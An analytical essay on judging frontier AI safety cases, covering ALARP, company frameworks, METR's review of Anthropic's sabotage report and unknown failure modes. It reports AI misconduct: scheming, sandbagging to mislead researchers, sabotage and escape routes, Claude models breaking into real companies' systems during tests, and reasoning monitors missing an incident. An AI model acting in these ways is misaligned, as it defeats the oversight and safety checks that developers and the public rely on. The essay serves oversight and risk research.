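A qualitative standard describes in words what a developer must do or show, so a reviewer can judge a safety case without trusting the developer's figure of 1 in 10,000 or anyone's percentage for confidence. Courts regularly decide whether an employer did enough to protect its workers, and they rarely calculate a probability. A qualitative standard works if reviewers who see the same evidence mostly reach the same verdict, and if a developer could fail it. Several standards now used for frontier AI struggle to meet the second condition, because it is hard to name a finding that would violate them.

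### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law offers the most developed standard of this kind. Under ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board argued that it could not prop up every roadway in its mines. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and is excused only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

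The duty would first require the paused developer to list everything else it could do to reduce risk. It might add a second monitor, give the model fewer permissions, or have hired attackers test the sandbox for another month. HSE, the workplace safety regulator, expects firms to adopt recognised good practice first, usually without any calculation. The developer would then compare the cost of each remaining measure with the reduction in risk. HSE does not let a firm reject a measure because it can't afford it.

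The comparison deliberately favours safety. A developer must adopt a measure even if it costs somewhat more than it gains, and may refuse only when the cost is grossly disproportionate. The law sets no ratio for gross disproportion, but HSE's guidance cites figures from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, where costs could reach three times the benefit for risks to workers, and between two and ten times for risks to the public, depending on the level of risk.

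Suppose a safeguard would halve a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an event that kills 1,000 people. It would save 0.05 lives a year on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, roughly the value British officials use, the benefit is £100,000 a year. At a cost-to-benefit ratio of ten, the developer must buy the safeguard if it costs less than £1 million a year. If the event is human extinction, the same safeguard saves 400,000 lives a year on average, and the limit rises to £8 trillion a year, so no AI company could refuse a working safeguard because of its cost.

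ALARP also assigns the burden of proof. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer accused of breaking this duty must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The paused developer would therefore have to show that a second monitor isn't worth the money, without its critics first having to show that it is.

Above HSE's upper limit for the public, the same 1 in 10,000 a year, cost cannot justify leaving a risk in place except in unusual circumstances. The developer's claim that its risk is just below that limit therefore only entitles it to begin arguing that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It must still go through its list of further measures.

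An existential catastrophe seems infinitely severe, so even a negligible chance of one seems to pose an infinite risk. Feakins and colleagues think ALARP can help with this problem, because it would let the person responsible go ahead once the cost of reducing the risk further was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the loss really is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate, and the developer can never stop adding safeguards. ALARP solves the problem only if someone puts a finite value on the loss. Even then, staying paused is the most effective safeguard available, and ALARP usually governs how to run an activity after somebody has decided to allow it.

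Frontier AI also lacks the recognised good practice that other industries mostly rely on. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers elsewhere derive their safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which AI developers do not yet have. A developer would therefore largely draw up its own list of possible measures. It can still clearly fail this standard if a reviewer names one cheap, effective measure that it left out and can't justify leaving out.

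### Established safety engineering

AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aircraft and nuclear reactors. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record supports the method only if researchers also adopt the practices behind it, and they find that many have not. In one published template, for example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence supports it.

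The developer would first try to eliminate each hazard, meaning each potential source of harm. If that is impossible, the developer would make the harm less likely or less severe and record what it did in a hazard log. A named "risk owner" would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

Their worked case uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects each claim to the claims and evidence that support it. The top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events could make it false. The model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it could be deceptively aligned, meaning it appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. For each event, the diagram has separate claims about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, each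 supported by evidence.

For weapons, the reasoning is roughly that the developer can't remove all the relevant science from its training data, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Some will still get through, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Human feedback can also make the model sycophantic, a side effect the risk owner may decide to accept.

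A reviewer can use such a diagram to find gaps, such as a hazard with no controls after deployment, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the evidence is good enough. The evidence in the worked case comes from published research, with no threshold for what would be sufficient. Feakins and colleagues mention an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research cut a model's rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. That decision should depend on what the model could do in the remaining cases, which the risk owner must judge because the notation doesn't specify it.

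*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) extends the safety case beyond the AI model. Its researchers are mostly at the University of York, and Habli also co-wrote the paper with Feakins. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness, and justifies the trade-offs to the people affected or their representatives. An integrated argument connects technical claims to social ones. For example, a developer that relies on staff to overrule an AI system must also show that they feel able to disagree with it. A grounded argument follows long-established safety practice, including the rule that a more critical, novel or uncertain system needs more detailed argument and evidence.

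The full case combines four arguments, about ethics, the wider system, any AI models built for one purpose, and any general-purpose models. The paused developer would probably put most of its effort into the argument about general-purpose models. Under the BIG approach, it would also have to defend its sandbox, alarms and staffing, and explain why people outside the company should bear the risk. This gives a reviewer more places to find a flaw, but no criterion for when to stop looking.

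Habli and colleagues also concede that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way to regulate industry, and that firms have adopted them mainly because they seem sensible. This weakens the argument from safety cases' record in aviation and nuclear power. The advice to start from hazards does not depend on that record, because a developer can hardly claim to have controlled hazards it has not listed.

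### The wording in company documents

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all use qualitative standards, and their wording differs in how easily evidence could contradict it.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model unless residual risk is within "acceptable levels". Whether the model has crossed a danger threshold is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI does not define "acceptable", so no test result could show by itself that a risk is too high. But the company also commits to documenting the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification. If it documented that its case depends on monitors catching sabotage, a test in which the monitors missed the model's sabotage would show that the standard was unmet. OpenAI has also treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule this out, which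 puts the burden of proof on the developer, as ALARP would.

Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" at which a model needs extra safeguards. Habli and colleagues quote one for a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". A trial could test this by comparing novices who use the model with novices who have only the internet. If the first group did much better, the model would have reached the level, although people could disagree about how much better counts as "significantly". These levels determine when safeguards are necessary. On whether safeguards are sufficient, Google DeepMind wrote in September 2025 that its safety case reviews show how it has reduced risks to "manageable levels". An attack that reliably got around the safeguards would be strong evidence against such a claim, but the company could still call the remaining risk manageable.

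Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) says developers should make a "strong argument" that models with wide access to sensitive systems will not commit sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic expects early arguments to rely on what models can't do, and later ones on monitoring, restricted access and evidence that models don't tend to deceive people. A model that sabotaged a test project without being detected would undermine the first kind of argument. Evidence that a model had manipulated its own safety tests would undermine almost any argument that relied on them.

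Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The "strong argument" standard is part of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, and the company has promised to meet it only in certain circumstances.

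### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. According to PC Gamer, its original policy said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* similarly describes the early commitment as a promise to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels.

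Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such arguments, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. If a competitor merely adopts one better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a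 significant effort to match it, but not to delay.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company. A study by the research organisation RAND described its highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

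Anthropic's underlying worry was competition. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. The company could have kept its old promise by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the subject closely saw Anthropic's retreat as a broken promise, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause.

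In its defence, Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and a later update made clear that it may pause whenever it thinks fit. But as critics point out, a promise that the company can rewrite when it becomes hard to keep gives outsiders little assurance. Anthropic's reasons explain why the old standard was hard to meet, but they don't show that the risk of going ahead without meeting it is acceptable.

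The new policy partly addresses this. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. It must admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models pose similar ones. But a developer without a clear lead is now mostly bound to explain the risk, whereas before it was bound to keep the risk acceptable.

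Qualitative thresholds are also easy to change. In February, Anthropic defined its threshold for automated research as the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April, it clarified that it meant progress in overall AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July, it added that a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools merely make up for a slowdown from other causes. The promises to delay depend on this threshold, so every rewording can change when they apply. Each change may still be reasonable, and Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define.

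### One verdict and its review

The clearest example of a qualitative verdict in practice is Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, finished in October 2025. Anthropic (2025) defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from its model Claude Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible". The company gave no probability because its staff did not understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on one.

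The verdict was based on three general claims about the model. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed these claims and published its disagreements in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 | Some of its evidence | METR's response |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work | Frequent, obvious errors in tests and ordinary use, as with earlier models | Agreed, but thought a very expensive set-up might make it reliable at hour-long software tasks |
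| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks | When it had a secret harmful side task, its written reasoning kept mentioning the task | Mostly agreed, but found "complex" too vague and thought the claim did not cover simple hidden reasoning |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay stable from one interaction to the next | An alignment audit, monitoring, and audit trials on models with deliberately planted flaws | Mostly agreed, but thought the conclusions might be overconfident |

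Anthropic then examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as the model planting flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models, or escaping and operating independently. Anthropic was least able to rule out the model leaking company secrets to harm it, but this route was also the furthest from a catastrophe. The company was less reassured about single harmful acts than about long, secret plans.

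METR saw far more than the public did. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team whose job was to find flaws, sample data from its alignment tests, and internal evidence about the model's abilities. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm and followed up in writing and in interviews with key staff. It asked how Anthropic had checked its monitors, what Anthropic had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had raised concerns as a whistleblower. METR also checked the redactions and thought they were justified.

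METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, and on all nine routes. Its main doubt was about reasoning that the model might never write down. Anthropic had acknowledged that its training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. METR argued that the model could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss. It considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models, and did not think a model as limited as Opus 4 could do serious damage this way.

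METR's reviewers also rejected some of the supporting arguments. Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to trick prompts as a sign of limited ability, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Anthropic also thought a model would gain little by hiding its abilities. METR replied that a model might hide them to mislead researchers while it waited for a better opportunity.

METR's most useful criticism, which applies to qualitative cases in general, was that Anthropic had not specified which evidence would change its conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. Without this, a reader can accept several objections and still not know whether the conclusion of "very low" holds.

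People may also agree on the wording while disagreeing about the size of the risk. In the 1950s, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues who had jointly approved the phrase "serious possibility" what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Anthropic and METR could both sincerely call a risk very low if one meant 1 in 1,000 and the other meant 1 in a million.

### From "very low" to "low"

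When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the threshold, and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published another sabotage report, again concluding that the risk was very low but not negligible.

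In March, METR (2026) agreed with the verdict but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A paused developer can't offer that reassurance, because nobody outside the company has used the model it wants to continue training. In May, METR (2026) published its assessment of another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, the argument that there was also very little catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research.

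In its next Risk Report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company deserves some credit for publishing a less favourable assessment of itself. But the two labels don't show whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold, or how much further it could rise before Anthropic would stop.

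That article's headline reported a different problem. For eleven months, Anthropic had run contractors' conversations with its models without its bioweapon filters. Such filters are among the protections the company commits to maintaining. A safety case can describe a safeguard accurately and still fail if the safeguard is switched off for some users. Reviewers therefore need records of how the safeguard operates as well as a description of it.

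### Scorecards

Two organisations have graded these company policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI developers manage risk. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal without inventing new practices.

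Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Companies also often reserved the right to decide later, writing that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies set a measurable level of danger and a measurable level of effectiveness that safeguards must reach if a model becomes that dangerous. If the safeguards can't reach that level, the company should pause.

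The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. And AI companies will score low on a framework drawn from aviation because their industry has had only a few years to develop its rules. Even so, Stelling and colleagues asked only for measurable conditions, whether quantitative or qualitative. For example, anyone can check whether the statement "Outside testers with full access failed to get sabotage past the monitors in two months of trying" is true, even though it gives no probability of catastrophe.

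In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable and divide them into tiers. A panel of seven experts, including Stuart Russell, had graded nine companies using public documents and a survey. For safety frameworks, the panel gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The institute reported that the companies' frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

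A company gains nothing by promising that its risk is below 1 in 10,000 if it can't show this. For now, it is more realistic to require measurable thresholds for tests and safeguards than a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

### Nimrod and the search for confirmation

The most serious objection to qualitative safety cases is that the people who write them are looking for reasons to believe that the system is safe. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case, completed in 2005. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades.

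In 2009, an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the deaths. Nearly everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that. BAE Systems, which wrote the case, left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. Feakins and colleagues call documents of this kind, which merely rubber-stamp a decision, "paper safety".

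They report that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has raised a similar objection to safety cases for frontier AI. Greenblatt thinks that arguing for safety harms developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. A new name would not help much if the writers still wanted to conclude that the system was safe. Anthropic calls its documents Risk Reports and promises significant effort to investigate the case for risk, but its staff still write them and its executives still approve them.

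Independent challenge is the usual reply, and Barrett and colleagues also recommend it, but it was useless for the Nimrod because the independent adviser did not do the work. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, supported the safety case although, according to Haddon-Cave, it had not read BAE's reports.

METR's review of the pilot report is more encouraging, because outside criticism improved the report. METR read the full argument, asked for evidence that Anthropic had not offered, and published its disagreements. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the final review listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new.

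Anthropic has since written rules for such reviews. The rules exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there, and let reviewers publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, must approve the choice of reviewer. But a full external review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one. Anthropic's executives approve the report before the reviewers comment on it. The reviewers receive it up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to respond.

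That order would defeat the purpose for a paused developer, because training could restart before the criticism arrived. The reviewer would have to finish first, and the developer would have to answer each serious objection before anyone approved the restart. The pilot was also an easy test of the reviewer's independence, because Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 did not need such a report, and no decision depended on the verdict. A reviewer who finds a serious flaw while an expensive training run is paused will face much more pressure to call it minor.

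## Failure modes nobody has identified

Even fully independent reviewers can check only the hazards that somebody has thought of. An unknown failure mode is a way of causing harm that the safety case omits because nobody has identified it. The paused developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000 might cover theft of the model, escape through the network and a dozen other dangers. A hazard missing from that list adds nothing to the estimate, although nobody believes its true probability is zero.

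### Three kinds of uncertainty

Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) sort gaps in knowledge into three kinds in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A PRA is a probabilistic risk assessment, the kind of calculation that Rasmussen's team made for reactors.

Parameter uncertainty, the kind a margin of error covers, is uncertainty about the value of a quantity that everyone agrees belongs in the calculation, such as how often a pump fails to start.

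Model uncertainty arises when experts have not settled on how to represent something. For example, engineers disagree about how seals that have lost cooling behave in a reactor's coolant pumps. The analyst can repeat the calculation under each credible alternative and see whether the decision changes. An AI developer could do this for two monitors, first assuming that they fail independently and then assuming that they miss the same things.

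Completeness uncertainty is uncertainty about what the calculation leaves out. Analysts know about some omissions. For example, a plant may have no earthquake study, or its engineers may have judged fires started by earthquakes too unlikely to matter. For these, Drouin and colleagues allow a bounding analysis, in which the analyst assumes the worst outcome that relevant experts find credible and shows that even this would not affect the decision. This requires knowing what is missing, so Drouin and colleagues rely on other methods, such as safety margins, for omissions nobody knows about.

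Completeness uncertainty is the hardest of the three to quantify. An analyst can vary a parameter or swap one model for another, but can't vary something the calculation leaves out. The NRC's guide to changes at licensed plants calls the size of an unanalysed contribution "difficult (if not impossible)" to determine. The total-probability formula for a flawed argument can account for missing hazards, but only if someone supplies a number for them.

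### Why unlisted hazards may dominate

Developers build safeguards against the hazards they have listed, so the remaining risk tends to come from hazards they haven't. Suppose the listed hazards initially carry a risk of 1 in 100 a year and the unlisted ones 1 in 1,000. If safeguards cut the listed risk to 1 in 10,000 but don't affect the unlisted risk, the total is about 1 in 900, and unlisted hazards account for 91% of it. Further safeguards against the listed hazards would barely lower the total.

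Aviation shows a similar pattern. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check that a system met its safety requirements. Investigators have traced all the failures to the earlier work of deciding what could go wrong and what the requirements should be. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single sensor failing.

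A careful search could have found that fault and many other failure modes that come as a surprise. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems. Some of the failure modes a developer calls unknown are therefore ones it has not looked for, and a few weeks of work could reduce their number.

Reactor accidents give a rough measure of the risk that hazard lists leave out. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts three accidents with core melting in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 1 per 5,000 reactor-years. This is four times Rasmussen's estimate of 1 per 20,000. The paper attributes only Fukushima to a known risk. Rasmussen's study had not allowed for the inadequate control room instruments at Three Mile Island,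 and risk analyses did not yet cover the kind of errors operators made at Chernobyl. Counting Fukushima alone gives a rate of 1 per 15,000, close to Rasmussen's figure. Three accidents can't prove much, and Chernobyl's design was very different from the American plants in the study. But we would expect this result if analysts had estimated the listed hazards fairly well and left others out.

The problem is probably worse for new AI capabilities. Engineers compile hazard lists largely from past failures, and a new capability has no past failures to list. Unlike a pipe or a pump, a capable model can also look for routes that its developers missed.

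### Counting surprises

Nobody can count unseen hazards, but a developer can record how often it meets a new one. Suppose the paused developer has logged 200 incidents and sorted them by type, and 6 of them are the only one of their type. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, puts the chance that the next incident is of a new type at

6 / 200 = 3%.

To see why, take each incident in turn and pretend it arrived last. It would have been a surprise only if none of the other 199 were of its type, which is true of 6 incidents. The estimate is rough, because chance could easily have produced a few more or fewer one-off incidents. The true figure might well be 1% or 6%.

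The estimate also leaves out severity. If the developer has 50 incidents a year, it should expect one or two new types. For the annual chance of catastrophe from this source to stay below 1 in 10,000, fewer than about 1 in 15,000 new types would have to be catastrophic, and 200 mild incidents are too few to show that.

A developer that checks the estimate after every test may also stop when it is low by chance. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised a bound that stays valid however often the developer looks. In a simplified version, an imagined gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that at least 3% of tests still produce a new type of failure. Each test without a new type multiplies the gambler's money by 1.03, and each test with one multiplies it by 0.03. These terms are fair if the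 true rate is exactly 3%. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. After 102 tests in a row without a new type, the gambler has just over $20, so the developer can reject the claim with 95% confidence. The full method spreads the money over bets of different sizes and starting times, so that one early failure of a new type does not wipe out most of it.

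Both methods assume that the next incident comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Li and colleagues prove that the chance of a new type can only fall as testing continues, but only for a fixed system with a fixed pattern of use, and training changes the system. If the developer's model learns to write and run programs, it can fail in ways that were impossible when the 200 incidents occurred, and the rate of surprises can jump from 3% to any level. Li and colleagues can correct for a known difference between test tasks and real ones, but nobody knows in advance how a half-trained model will differ from the finished one.

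Even small changes can increase risk unexpectedly. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Space Shuttle's fuel tank, more debris struck the spacecraft. Benjamin and colleagues report that this raised the risk of losing the crew by about 80%.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the Good-Turing method to estimate the chance that an attacker finds a security weakness the tester missed. The estimate assumes that the attacker has no more resources and no better tools than the tester. That assumption may stop holding when the attacker is a model that probes its own sandbox and becomes more capable during training.

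The estimate also depends on how the developer sorts its incidents. If it files everything under "model exceeded its permissions", no type occurs only once and the estimate falls to zero. Li and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which a failure is new if the existing fixes would not have dealt with it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) also counts situations the system has encountered too few times to handle reliably, since one encounter may not be enough.

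When hazards are numerous and individually very rare, finding and fixing them one at a time barely reduces the total risk. If 10,000 hazards each have a 1 in a million chance of appearing in a test, their combined chance is about 1%, and fixing 100 of them lowers it only to 0.99%. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) warns that self-driving cars may face this situation, which would leave a non-negligible risk after release.

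### A false assumption about a test

In September 2026, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. A safety case that described these tests as sealed off would have matched the instructions but been wrong, and every estimate that relied on that description would have been wrong too.

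Anthropic's search for such incidents was also incomplete. In July, it reported three after reviewing 141,006 test runs that could have had internet access. In August, it came across more runs with access that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The wider scan is much better evidence than the first search, although it could detect only incidents that left signs of internet access.

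Whether these incidents count as unknown failure modes depends on how failures are classified. Anthropic says they were severe cases of recklessness and of a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, both of which it had seen before, so on that view none is a new type. Under Li and colleagues' rule, at least the first incident would be new, because the safeguards in place during the tests did not stop it. Anthropic also admits that it did not anticipate the incidents in its testing before release. None of its tests had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the setting was real. It has since added such a test and thinks that other gaps probably remain.

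### Adding an allowance or setting a floor

A reviewer who knows that the list of failure modes is incomplete, but still has to decide whether training may resume, can increase the risk estimate. Benjamin and colleagues used the history of spacecraft, reactors and military equipment to work out how large the increase should be. For the Space Shuttle, they used a risk analysis from late in the programme to recalculate the danger of earlier flights, with and without the hazards revealed by its two fatal accidents. Just before the Challenger disaster, the real risk was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have found. The ratio was about ten for early Soyuz rockets and close to one for the Delta rocket, which replaced the unreliable parts of an older design.

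The table applies some of their suggested allowances to the paused developer.

| Conditions | Unlisted risk as a multiple of listed risk | The developer's 1 in 10,000 becomes | Listed risk needed to keep the total at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk now steady | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety first | about 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
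| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety first | about 2 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 30,000 |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | about 4 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Technology well beyond existing knowledge, extreme time pressure, safety a low priority | up to 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A frontier developer that is losing money during a pause probably belongs in one of the last two rows. But the ratios come from machines that failed often. According to the later analysis, the Shuttle's first flight had about a 1 in 12 chance of killing its crew. Nobody has shown that the same ratios hold when the risk is 1 in 10,000.

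A multiplier also shrinks the allowance whenever the developer lowers its estimate for listed hazards. Benjamin and colleagues defend this by arguing that a fix often protects against more than its intended target, though they concede that a narrow fix would not. For example, after the Columbia disaster, NASA inspected each Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, which also revealed damage from tiny meteoroids.

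The allowance does not work if the harm is irreversible. In the rocket programmes, the total risk halved after about 40 flights because engineers fixed the cause of each failure after it occurred, but nobody would be left to do this after an extinction.

Instead of adding to the estimate, a reviewer can refuse to believe any figure below a floor. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, start from the record of similar systems. Rocket failure rates have levelled off at around 1 in 200 launches, so they would doubt that a new design could do better than, say, 1 in 500, whatever its list of hazards implied. If Pₜ is the total chance of failure that experience suggests and Pₖ is the chance from known causes, and the two sets of causes are independent, the chance from unknown causes is

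Pᵤ = (Pₜ − Pₖ) / (1 − Pₖ).

With a total of 30% and known causes at 10%, unknown causes come to about 22%.

Suppose a reviewer sets a floor of 1 in 1,000 a year on the risk it will credit to any new kind of safety argument. The paused developer would then exceed its limit tenfold, however good its evidence was. A floor above the limit in effect refuses permission, and the developer gains nothing by making the system safer. Reviewers also lack a long series of comparable AI systems from which to derive a floor for catastrophe. A floor makes more sense for a component with a record. Models at more than one company have reached systems outside their test environments, so a reviewer could reasonably dismiss a claim that a sandbox has a one in a million chance of failing.

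### Safeguards that work whatever the cause

Defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection, can make people safer, while changing the number does not. The NRC describes the purpose of defence in depth as compensating for uncertainty, including a lack of experience with new technology. A layer can work even against an unforeseen fault. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a reactor's protection system keeps a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, within set limits. It does not need detailed information about what is happening in the core.

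The paused developer could remove every physical connection between the sandbox and the internet. It could also add a device, outside the model's control, that cuts the power if too much data leaves the training computers. If the device stops nine in ten dangerous events whatever their cause, it reduces a 1 in 1,000 risk from unidentified hazards to 1 in 10,000. It also acts before the harm occurs, so it remains useful when the harm would be irreversible.

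That calculation fails if the safeguard shares a weakness with what it guards against. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the company's incidents. They would have missed the most serious one, because the model's reasoning led the monitors to treat the setting as a simulation. The company's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

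The NRC asks plants to look for shared weaknesses of this kind before making a change. It also objects to relying too heavily on procedures instead of engineered protection. By that standard, telling staff to check the network settings is a poor substitute for using hardware with no outside connection.

Even an independent safeguard stops only the harm that has to pass through it. A model could stay inside its sandbox and quietly sabotage the safety research it was helping with, without tripping the device on the power supply. The reviewer can't rule out other ways around the safeguard without relying on the same incomplete list of failure modes.

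### Approving a small step, or nothing

A reviewer can approve less than the developer asked for. The NRC lets a plant make up for weak analysis by limiting how widely it applies a change, and expects monitoring to reveal any decline long before the public is in danger. The reviewer might let the paused developer train for two weeks with a twentieth of the planned computing power. Permission would then lapse unless the reviewer renewed it, so the developer would have to justify continuing, rather than the reviewer having to find grounds to stop, as under open-ended approval.

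Of the five responses, only this one produces evidence about the new system as it trains. However, twenty such steps could together carry as much risk as the full run, and some abilities may appear only at full scale, so a safe first step might show little about the tenth. Monitoring can also be too slow. Anthropic found its January incident in August. By then, a reviewer could have renewed a monthly permission six times on an apparently clean record. Each renewal should wait until someone has finished examining the previous step.

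A developer can also lose the ability to reverse a small step. If someone steals the model, or the model copies itself to outside computers, deleting the developer's own copy leaves the others in place.

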